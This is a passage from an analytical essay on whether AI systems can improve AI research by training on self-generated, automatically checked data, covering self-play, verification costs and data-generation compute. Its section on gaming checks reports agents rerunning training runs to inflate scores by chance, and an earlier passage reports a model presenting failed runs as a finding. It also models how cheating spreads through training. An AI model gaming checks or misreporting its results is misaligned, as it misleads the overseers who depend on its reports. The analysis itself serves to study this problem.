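DeepMind's programs had perfect knowledge of the rules, which they used to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to decide who had won. Even with the rules known, deciding the winner took some care in Go. The scoring systems that people use aren't well defined if a game stops early, so DeepMind used a stricter one in training.

AI research has no set of rules from which a program could calculate an experiment's result, so someone has to run the experiment. The result may also be less clear than a win or a loss, since a new architecture can reduce a small model's errors but fail to help a large one. Whether developers can check enough of AI research with little time and compute is a separate question.

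Self-play also provides an opponent that is always as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays a champion loses every game and can't tell good moves from bad ones by the results. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games, so each result carries close to one bit of information, the maximum for a game that ends in a win or a loss. The difficulty of a fixed set of research problems doesn't adjust to the learner.

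Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites Narayanan and Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars as a warning. Self-driving cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical considerations limited the speed of each round. AI research happens mostly on computers, so its rounds should be faster than those for self-driving cars, but much slower than AlphaZero's.

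### Language models that learn from their own answers

For language models, repeated sampling usually replaces tree search. In STaR, an early example from 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning for each question, then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar idea on a much larger scale for DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025. It applied reinforcement learning, without any human-written reasoning, to a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated), the reward came only from automatic checks of the answers and their format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school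 students. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised its score to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To produce a more usable model, DeepSeek added a stage of expert iteration. A later version generated many answers, and DeepSeek kept the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it also outscored DeepSeek's V3 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, by 71.5% to 59.1%. The paper credits such gains mainly to large-scale reinforcement learning.

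### Language models that set their own tasks

R1 still learned from problems that people had chosen. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed those as well. Their model both sets and solves programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out whichever of the three is missing. Running the program checks the answer, and running it twice helps weed out programs that behave randomly. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

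The model also receives a reward for setting puzzles of the right difficulty, which takes the place of an evenly matched opponent. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the puzzle. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of its attempts that succeed.

After this training, a coding model with 7 billion weights averaged 50.4 across coding and maths benchmarks, up from 40.2. The best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in maths, although the puzzles were all about code. But the gains depended heavily on what the model could already do. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker starting point, gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-chosen maths problems.

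Later studies moved to more realistic tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), coding agents insert bugs into real software and repair them. These agents outperformed others trained on human-written bug reports and tests. *SCOPE* (2026) extends the approach to research questions and writing, which have no exact answer to check against.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) compared self-generated data with human reference solutions. Training on self-generated data without human-chosen questions gave a small Gemma 4 model 88% of the gain it got from the human solutions. When the model could reason before answering, self-generated data worked at least as well as the human solutions. All these models had learned from human text in pretraining, so their "zero data" methods replaced human data only in the last stage of training.

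### Where the loops level off

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a loop of this kind for much longer than earlier studies had. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the theorems left 1,346 of them (about 40%) unsolved.

They then had one copy of the model write easier problems related to the unsolved theorems, while another copy graded them for relevance and clarity. In fewer than 80 rounds, the solver passed the level where ordinary reinforcement learning was expected to stop improving. It eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems. After 200 rounds, it had also solved more of the full set than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family did in four attempts per theorem. The comparison favors the small model, which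 had 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes.

Even this loop was approaching a limit. By fitting a curve to its progress, Bailey and colleagues estimated that it would level off at 67% of the theorems, compared with about 60% for ordinary reinforcement learning. They also changed parts of the method to see what held it back:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The problem-writer doesn't see the unsolved theorems, and nobody grades its problems | It writes plenty of hard problems, but the solver does no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning |
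| The problem-writer stops learning | The solver soon masters the kinds of problems it writes |
| Nobody grades the problems | Conclusions become almost ten times as long, and most are strings of alternatives joined by "or" |
| The solver's answers become too uniform | It solves each problem every time or never, so the problem-writer gets no reward to learn from |

Grading improved the estimated final score by only 1.6 percentage points, not much more than the uncertainty in the fit. Showing the problem-writer the unsolved theorems seems to have mattered more. People supplied those theorems, so the loop still needed some human guidance about what was worth learning. Unsolved problems are at least easy to find in AI research.

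Other loops have failed completely. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), one role writes short programs and another predicts what they will print. Without a filter on which tasks entered training, performance collapsed irreversibly with every reward the researchers tried. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, who rewarded models for consistent rather than correct answers. The models learned to maximize consistency by giving the same stock answer to every question.

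Some methods stop at human level by design. In one such method, SPIN, a model trains against its own previous version with human answers as the target. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that this training provably converges on the distribution of the human data.

The published evidence comes mostly from small models, and a company with more compute might get much further. In the Absolute Zero experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to stop improving on tasks like its training puzzles after about 200 training steps, while the larger models kept improving. Developers have to solve the problems behind such plateaus, but the plateaus don't show how far a well-designed loop could take a leading model.

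### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even a well-designed loop could run out of improvements if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), supports this possibility. It found that base models catch up with versions trained with reinforcement learning if both get enough attempts at each problem.

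Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable but its answers less varied. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt at each rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 400 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

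*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does create new abilities. Its theory and experiments suggest that a model can improve at small tasks it sometimes solves, then combine them into long chains of reasoning that the base model didn't produce. This is plausible because greater reliability at each step can make a long task newly achievable in practice, even if the base model could already do every step. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 100-step task about once in five billion attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 170 attempts, and at 99%, more than a third of the time.

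Bailey and colleagues' results also suggest that well-chosen tasks can extend what a model can do, since their solver proved theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never reached. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, published in October 2026, calls the wider question unresolved. It traces the gains on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

AI research consists largely of long tasks, so greater reliability could help a great deal even if the model learned no new steps from reinforcement learning. But those gains would end once the model made few mistakes. It would need another round of pretraining to learn steps that the base model never got right.

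### Pretraining on generated data

A new base model needs data too, and no simple test can show whether a page of ordinary text is worth learning from. Repeatedly training models on unfiltered output from earlier models can cause model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Each generation loses some of the variety in the original data, starting with whatever is rare.

Suppose each generation writes 1,000 pages for the next to train on, and one page in a thousand mentions some obscure fact. The chance that none of the new pages mentions it is 0.999^1000, or 37%. Once the fact has disappeared, later generations can't recover it. By the tenth generation, the chance that it has been lost is about 84%.

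Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that developers can prevent this by keeping the original data and adding generated data to it. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the random errors in each new dataset contribute one unit of squared error. If each dataset replaces the last, the total after 100 generations is 100 units. If developers keep every dataset, the hundredth makes up a hundredth of the whole and adds 1/100² of a unit. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

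Developers can keep human text indefinitely, so this kind of collapse shouldn't be a serious obstacle. But keeping the old data only limits the damage. It doesn't improve the model, since 1.64 units of error is still more than one. Improvement requires some way of selecting the good output.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested different filters by training two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations. Without a filter, the models at first became better at building meaning systematically from smaller parts, and then got worse, so a few good generations are weak evidence that training on self-generated data is stable. Selecting text by how well it served a task sustained the improvement, while discarding text at random did not.

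In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried pretraining without any human data. One network writes short computer programs, and a second learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward for programs that build on what the second has recently been learning. Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding difficulty instead, but random numbers are difficult to predict and teach the second network nothing.

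With more computation, the learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images and music, even though it had never trained on any. (The researchers did use some real text and DNA sequences to choose the training settings.) Programs drawn at random produced much slower progress. To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues divide the value of data into two parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

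L is the prediction error and N is the size of the network. D_u measures how much information the data contains about patterns that occur almost everywhere, such as repetition and nesting, and D_c measures how much it contains about one particular world. The other symbols are constants. Self-play can keep increasing D_u but leaves D_c unchanged, so the error cannot fall below E + B/D_c^β.

The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and nobody knows whether the method would work at a useful size. But the limit in the equation would apply at any size unless new facts came from outside. For AI research, those facts include which architectures and training methods work, and automated researchers would have to run experiments to learn them.

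## Whether AI research can be checked cheaply enough to train on

Experiments can supply facts that no existing text contains. But a model that learns by trial and error needs a grade for each attempt, and one round of post-training can involve millions of attempts. Automated researchers could therefore learn from their own research only if something can grade most of it quickly and correctly.

### Why AI research looks easy to check

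Optimists point out that AI research happens on computers, so a model can carry out nearly every step without waiting for a laboratory or a factory. Most results are numbers that a program can read, such as a training loss (a measure of prediction errors), a run time or a test score. The research also happens inside the company that wants the data, so the company can record every attempt, see where its models go wrong and build scored tasks around those failures. Since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, the company can set problems that its current models can barely solve.

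Forethought adds that AI systems could do much of this work themselves. They could think for a long time to produce good demonstrations, write tests and rubrics (lists of grading criteria), and design RL environments.

The point about ownership is hard to dispute, because an AI company needs no outsider's permission to study its own research, whereas a bank can refuse to share its records. The point about numbers is weaker, because a numerical result may measure the wrong thing. For instance, a change that lowers the loss of a small model may not help a model thousands of times larger. Davidson also concedes that much less data exists on good research taste than on good code. If training on one part of research barely improves performance on the others, companies may have to build training tasks for most of a large and varied workflow.

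### Formal proof as the ideal case

Reliable checks take the least effort in formal mathematics. A proof written in Lean either passes the checker or fails, and no expert has to read it. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

People still have to check that a Lean statement captures the problem mathematicians had in mind, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. After OpenAI's models proved a result in Yang-Mills theory, a part of particle physics, physicists chosen by the company affirmed the Lean version. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, notes that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages. At ten pages a day, reading it would take almost four months. Checking a statement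 is far quicker, and people need to do it only once, however many times a model then attempts the proof.

AI research has no equivalent of Lean, so most of its verdicts have to come from experiments.

### What a verdict costs

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 research tasks, with 16 attempts at each task in each of 100 rounds. It would have to score 1.6 million attempts. The table shows estimated times for scoring them all on 100,000 GPUs used for nothing else.

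The times for code and kernels (small programs that carry out one operation on a chip) are rough guesses. The 40 hours for a small project is the limit *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set for each attempt at a research problem. The 3,000 hours for a new training method is what Epoch AI allowed each agent in an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The last row assumes a three-month run on 100,000 GPUs, about the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra.

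| Work | What decides whether it succeeded | GPU time per attempt | Time for 1.6 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | The tests pass | 1 minute | 16 minutes |
| Speeding up a kernel | Same output, shorter run time | 5 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Small training project | The trained model's score | 40 hours | 27 days |
| Finding a new training method | Gain over a strong existing method | 3,000 hours | 5.5 years |
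| Changing a full-scale model | The finished model's performance | 216 million hours | about 400,000 years |

The lower rows include the time spent doing the work as well as checking it, because the two are hard to separate in experimental research. Scoring a finished model in TasteVal typically takes under ten minutes, but the experiments that produce it can take up to 40 hours. A company might need fewer attempts, because a long project offers more to learn from than a bug fix. But to fit the search for new training methods into a week, it would have to cut the number of attempts from 1.6 million to 5,600.

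At full scale, a single label requires a three-month training run, which would cost $540 million at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. The label shows how well the whole recipe worked but not which of its changes helped. To isolate one change, the company would have to train a second model without it.

Random variation increases the number of runs that smaller experiments need. Two otherwise identical runs with different random starting points end with slightly different scores. If an improvement is as large as the typical spread between runs (one standard deviation), a researcher needs about eight runs with the change and eight without it to be reasonably confident that the improvement is real. An improvement half as large as the spread needs about 32 of each, and one a quarter as large needs about 128.

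Developers avoid most of this expense by experimenting on small models and extrapolating. This can mislead them because the gains from some important innovations depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. A model that could predict experiments' results would also save compute by screening ideas before developers test them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. On their measure, guessing that the last score will repeat gives an error of 0.61, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models had closed half of that gap, and on the current trend future models would close 90% of it by October 2030. However, these experiments were small. To predict results at full scale, a model would need examples of full-scale results, and every company has few of those.

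### Research with a clear score

TasteVal is the best evidence that AI can already do the cheaply checked part of research well. In each of its eight tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model, the AI under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the AI with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude's attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

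The models are improving mainly in how soon they reach a good result. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check. To find out how much this mattered, they reran four of the tasks without giving the models a score or telling them how scoring worked. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. For the older Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores, and with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

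Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when both could see the score, and about 9.5 times as efficient when neither could. Whatever made the newer model better at research with a visible score also seems to have helped when the score was hidden. This supports the hope that training on checkable tasks would improve the rest of research too, although even the harder versions had a definite score that the models couldn't see.

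Epoch AI's experiment was less encouraging. Epoch asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to find a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol did best, with a method that achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 found no real improvement. The agents had a clear score to aim at, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the result. Owen and Bye report that models still fell short when they had memorised the SDPO paper or been given its text, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle.

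### Research without one

Epoch AI also tested models on its own everyday work, which no program can grade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its benchmark index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, the best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

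An example from that round shows why such work is hard to grade automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A test that only checked whether the experiment ran and its numbers were consistent could easily have passed it.

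It is harder still to check whether a researcher chose the right question. The answer may depend on what other people build on the work years later, so developers have to use expert opinion instead. Anthropic did this for TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that is unrelated to TasteVal. Researchers agree with its labels about 77% of the time. A label that is right 77% of the time carries only 0.22 bits of information, compared with one bit if it were always right. A company can make up for this by collecting four or five times as many labels, but the labels would still record which proposals researchers like rather than which ones turn out to work.

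The evidence on whether models can produce new research ideas is mixed. In *rTaste* (2026), models read recent papers and proposed small follow-up experiments. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. But the human experts produced none either, so trying to invent something new may not be worthwhile with only 40 GPU-hours.

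All these tests measure what models can do now, not what they could learn from training. Their results fit a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues raise, that AI might advance rapidly at particular kinds of optimisation without getting better at every kind of algorithmic improvement. Suppose work that takes few resources to check makes up 80% of research time. If AI made that work instantaneous and the rest continued at its old pace, research would go only five times as fast.

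### When models game the check

A cheap check is useful only if passing it means the work is good. Models sometimes raise a score without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. In Epoch AI's experiment, both agents reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better result, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. The best of ten identical runs will on average beat the typical run by about 1.5 standard deviations, even though the method is no better. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all the agents' research carefully, which removes much of the saving.

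Training can turn a small amount of cheating into a large amount. Suppose a model tries a hard task honestly 99% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. It cheats the other 1% of the time, and 90% of its cheats pass the check. Cheats then make up 8% of the accepted attempts. If the next model is trained on those attempts and cheats 8% of the time, cheats make up 45% of its accepted attempts. Repeating the process raises the share to 88% for the model after that.

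Cheating spreads in this example because a cheat is more likely to pass than an honest attempt is to succeed. An auditor that caught 90% of cheats would reverse this, because only 9% of cheats would then pass, compared with 10% of honest attempts. But if honest attempts succeeded only 1% of the time, the auditor would have to catch about 99% of cheats. Cheating is therefore most dangerous on the hardest tasks, which are also the tasks a successor could learn the most from.

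Gamed results can also do damage even if no model learns to cheat from them. If a company believes a false result about a training method, it may build the next model with a method that doesn't work.

Careful auditing seems to help. After every TasteVal run, another AI searched the full transcripts and logs for rule-breaking, and Jaffe and Sherburn manually confirmed what it flagged. The AI flagged none of the leading models' final submissions, which Jaffe and Sherburn attribute partly to careful task and prompt design. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are much less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

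Such results suggest that developers can control gaming in finished models. They still need to audit the training data, because in the example above cheating took over within three rounds from a starting rate of 1%.

### Who builds the tasks

Someone also has to create the tasks and their checks. Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck in building RL environments. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to build tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. McIntyre said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and that rushing the work produces slop. He knows the work at first hand, but his company builds environments for several leading AI developers, so he also has a commercial reason to stress how hard experts are to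 replace. He accepts that the situation could eventually change.

Each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to design and build. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take roughly 300,000 hours, or a month's work for 2,000 specialists. At $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn assume for their experts, this would cost about $36 million, which is little compared with the billions that AI companies already spend on data. Finding 2,000 suitable people is harder. A company might do it once, but it would need that workforce all the time if each AI generation lasted a month and needed a new set of harder tasks.

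The usual reply is that AI can increasingly write the environments and rubrics itself. Zhao et al. and Bailey et al. showed that models can produce useful programming puzzles and theorems for themselves, but in those experiments a program could check every answer.

AI has done worse at writing tests of less clearly defined work. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI-written rubrics also need a grader, and if the grader is another AI, a model trained on its grades could learn to repeat the grader's mistakes.

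AI will therefore probably take over building environments first in areas such as coding, where results are already easy to check. For research that depends on judgement, Davidson suggests that companies could record their own researchers at work. McIntyre thinks such recordings are too unstructured to be much use with current training methods. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, adds that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run yet.

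Davidson expects human experts to remain useful until fairly late in an explosion, so companies could keep asking them to write and grade tasks. But the experts would work at human speed, however fast the AI researchers became.

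## What it costs in compute to make training data

A company with a fixed stock of chips can hire more experts, but it can generate more data only by taking computing time from training the next model, testing new ideas or running the AI researchers. The slowdown in the feedback loop depends on the share of compute that data generation uses, and even more on whether that share keeps growing.

### The cost per token

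Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight in the network, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about six, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Generating a token therefore takes about a third as much compute as training on it.

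Generating training data takes a lot of compute when developers throw most of it away. Suppose they generate k tokens for each one they keep, using a model the same size as the one they are training. Each kept token takes 2k operations per weight to generate and 6 to train on, so generation takes k/(k + 3) of the compute used for both. That share is half at k = 3 and 91% at k = 30.

Other assumptions change these figures a great deal:

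| Assumption | k at which generation costs as much as training | Generation's share at k = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator the same size as the new model | 3 | 91% |
| Generator a tenth of the size | 30 | 50% |
| Generator ten times the size | 0.3 | 99% |
| Same size, and an equally large model reads and grades every token | 1.5 | 95% |
| Same size, but generation uses the chips half as efficiently | 1.5 | 95% |
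| Same size, and the new model trains on each kept token four times | 12 | 71% |

The row on chip efficiency is realistic. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which is mostly generation.

A small generator is often good enough for simple work. *It's All Training* (2026) cites a finding that using models with more than about 3 billion weights to rewrite web pages brings diminishing returns. A generator of that size could write 300 tokens for each one kept before it used as much compute as training a network with 300 billion weights on the kept tokens. But rewriting a page takes far less skill than solving a new research problem, for which a company would probably need its best model.

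The compute needed for checking varies even more, from almost none for a unit test to 40 GPU-hours or more for a training experiment. For research data, the experiments could easily take more compute than generating the text.

### What developers spend

Leading companies may spend a large amount on generating data, but they don't publish the figure. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest includes whatever the companies spent on synthetic data.

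The percentages are shares of spending, not of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Epoch AI also warns that the OpenAI figure relies on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

Transformer reports guesses that data generation takes around 20% of compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a fifth would be $10 billion. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses the same 20%, which means the guesses may not be independent. It expects a leading company to divide its compute as follows:

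| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The forecast presents these numbers as a best guess, and the training figure looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Abandoned training runs could explain part of the difference, but experiments or data probably took more than the table shows.

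Developers of open models publish better evidence. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its emissions estimates imply that generating synthetic data took about a sixth of the energy, slightly more than all the final training runs together. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took the remaining two-thirds. A sixth is close to the 20% guess. However, the data was generated on older, less efficient chips, so its share of the useful computation was probably smaller.

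That sixth also excludes rollouts, the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, rollouts used 87% of the energy in the final stages of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning used about 5 times as much compute for inference as for training in the larger model, and about 14 times as much in the smaller one. (Calculated the same way as the smaller model's ratio, the larger model's would be 10.) The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with up to 8,576 GPUs for generating rollouts and 1,920 for training, so at peak capacity 82% of the GPUs were for generating rollouts.

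If generation takes five-sixths of post-training compute, AI 2027's figures imply that the company uses about 40% of its compute to make training data in 2026, with 20% going to synthetic data and another 20% to generation in post-training. The total would be about 38% in late 2027.

Synthetic pretraining data can be cheap per token. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly rewritten web pages, made for a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) reports that making the synthetic tokens took more than a million GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is about 30 cents per million tokens.

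Small models show the opposite pattern, because the generator can be much larger than the model it teaches. *It's All Training* describes an entire training corpus built from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, generating, checking and curating the data for that corpus took about 95% of the project's compute, and final training took 5%.

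### When data pays for itself

Using compute to improve data can also reduce the compute that training needs. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl argues that open projects should put at least 80% of their compute into data. If better data makes training m times as efficient, a developer can use up to 1 − 1/m of its compute on data and still get as good a model as before. Idahl finds reported gains of 6 to 9 times, which put this limit at 83% to 89%.

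But break-even is the point where the benefit disappears. If m is 6 and a developer uses 80% of its compute to make data, the 20% left for training is worth six times as much, so the overall gain is only 20%. If making the same data took 20% of its compute, the gain would be 380%.

Some of the largest gains did take very little compute. The FineWeb-Edu project filtered web text so well that models needed about an eighth as many tokens as they did with less carefully filtered web text. The whole project took roughly 80,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6% of a five-million-GPU-hour training run. However, leading developers have already stopped using the less carefully filtered text, and a feedback loop would need new gains of this kind in every generation.

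### If the share stays constant

Davidson and Houlden's forecast leaves out the compute spent on generating data. Their starting pace of progress already reflects the share of compute that data generation took in 2020–2024, but if that share is larger after full automation, the omission biases the forecast towards faster progress.

With their median values, the pace of software progress varies with experiment compute and with the number of AI researchers, each to the power 0.3. If data generation cuts the compute for experiments and for AI researchers to a fraction u of its former level, the pace falls to u^0.6 of its former level. The next table assumes that data generation took 20% of compute before full automation and takes a larger, constant share afterwards. The last column applies this slowdown to an explosion with an N of 5 and an initial doubling time of 11 days, and shows how long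 software takes to become infinitely good in the basic model.

| Data's share of compute | Compute left for other uses (before = 1) | Pace of progress (before = 1) | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 85 days |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 113 days |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 195 days |
| 91% | 0.11 | 0.27 | 314 days |

The slowdown is large in the bottom rows, but it happens only once. Each doubling still takes 87% as long as the one before, and r is still above 1. The loss to training runs is also one-off. A new model trained with 63% of the compute loses about two-thirds of a doubling in effective compute, which is equivalent to about one and a third doublings of software, or two to three weeks of progress.

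A rise from 20% to 50% slows the pace as much as lowering the initial speed-up from 8 to 6, which is a small change compared with Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 32. It could still matter for their three-year forecast. At a steady pace, 24 doublings would take 12 months instead of nine, so three years of progress would only just fit into one year.

### If the share keeps rising

A data share that grows with each generation does more damage, because it weakens the feedback itself. Suppose the compute left for research shrinks by the same percentage every time software doubles. If a fraction 2^(−q) remains after each doubling, the growth rate of software becomes proportional to

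S^(λα − β − 0.6q)

The extra term acts like a higher β, as if improvements were getting harder to find more quickly. The returns to software research fall from 0.3/β to 0.3/(β + 0.6q):

| Research compute lost per software doubling | r, if it would otherwise be 1.2 | r, if it would otherwise be 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.96 |

At the median r of 1.2, a loss of just under 6% per doubling is enough to stop progress from accelerating. Even a loss that looks moderate adds up over many doublings. If data starts at 20% of compute and the share left for everything else shrinks by 5% per doubling, data takes up 52% of compute after ten doublings and 77% after 24.

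Whether the share of compute used to make training data would rise depends mainly on how much compute each usable example takes. On fixed chips, a training run of a given length can put the same number of tokens through a network of the same size, however good the algorithms are, so better software doesn't in itself increase the amount of data a run needs. The share rises if developers have to generate more for each example they keep, or use more compute to check it.

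Harder tasks could have this effect. If a model solves one problem in ten, k is about 10 and generation takes 77% of the joint budget. If it solves one in a hundred, generation takes 97%, and the compute left for training falls by a factor of almost eight. But developers can choose tasks that suit the current model. The Olmo 3 team discarded problems that its models solved too often to learn from, and a company could also discard those that its models almost never solve. As the models improved, they would solve harder problems about as often as they had solved the earlier ones.

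If making training data takes a rising share of compute, checking the data is the more likely reason. Once models have mastered tasks that a program can score in minutes, they may have to learn from experiments that take thousands of GPU-hours each. No one has measured how quickly the compute needed for checking would rise with each doubling of software.

Growth in the compute used to generate data may also have inflated estimates of past progress. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho points out that measurements of training compute usually leave out the larger model that produced the synthetic data. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of some fixed ability fell tenfold, while data generation went from using almost no compute to using as much as the reduced training run. Total compute would have fallen only fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings of efficiency instead of 3.3. An estimate of r based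 on the tenfold figure would have to come down by 30%, for example from 1.2 to 0.84. Forethought's estimate is less exposed to this error because it starts from computer vision, not from recent language models.

### What keeps the share down

Software progress reduces the compute needed to generate data. Forethought lists several ways to run a model with less compute, such as storing its weights less precisely, removing some of them, and sending easier tasks to smaller models. It also estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of given ability by a factor of two to four. If each token takes half as much compute to generate, developers can discard twice as many tokens without increasing generation's share of compute. The saving is greatest for data that a model of fixed ability can produce. If each new generation of models needs data from the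 most capable model available, a company will probably use part of the gain to make that model better instead of smaller.

Companies can also reuse data. If n equally large training runs share one dataset, data generation's share of the compute falls to k/(k + 3n). With k at 30, ten runs lower it from 91% to 50%. For the Wikipedia-based corpus, a second, equally large training run would only lower it from 95% to about 90%. Since most research compute goes to work other than final runs, a dataset can serve many experiments before the final run uses it. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* adds that a good dataset stays useful for years, while a model soon becomes obsolete. But old data can't demonstrate skills that no earlier model had, so each new generation of models would still need some new data.

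Rollouts are harder to reuse, because a model learns best from its own recent attempts. But generating them is already part of reinforcement learning, which the same article calls "data compute in disguise", so adding separate compute for them would count it twice. Many reinforcement learning methods also use failed attempts, so developers don't have to discard them all.

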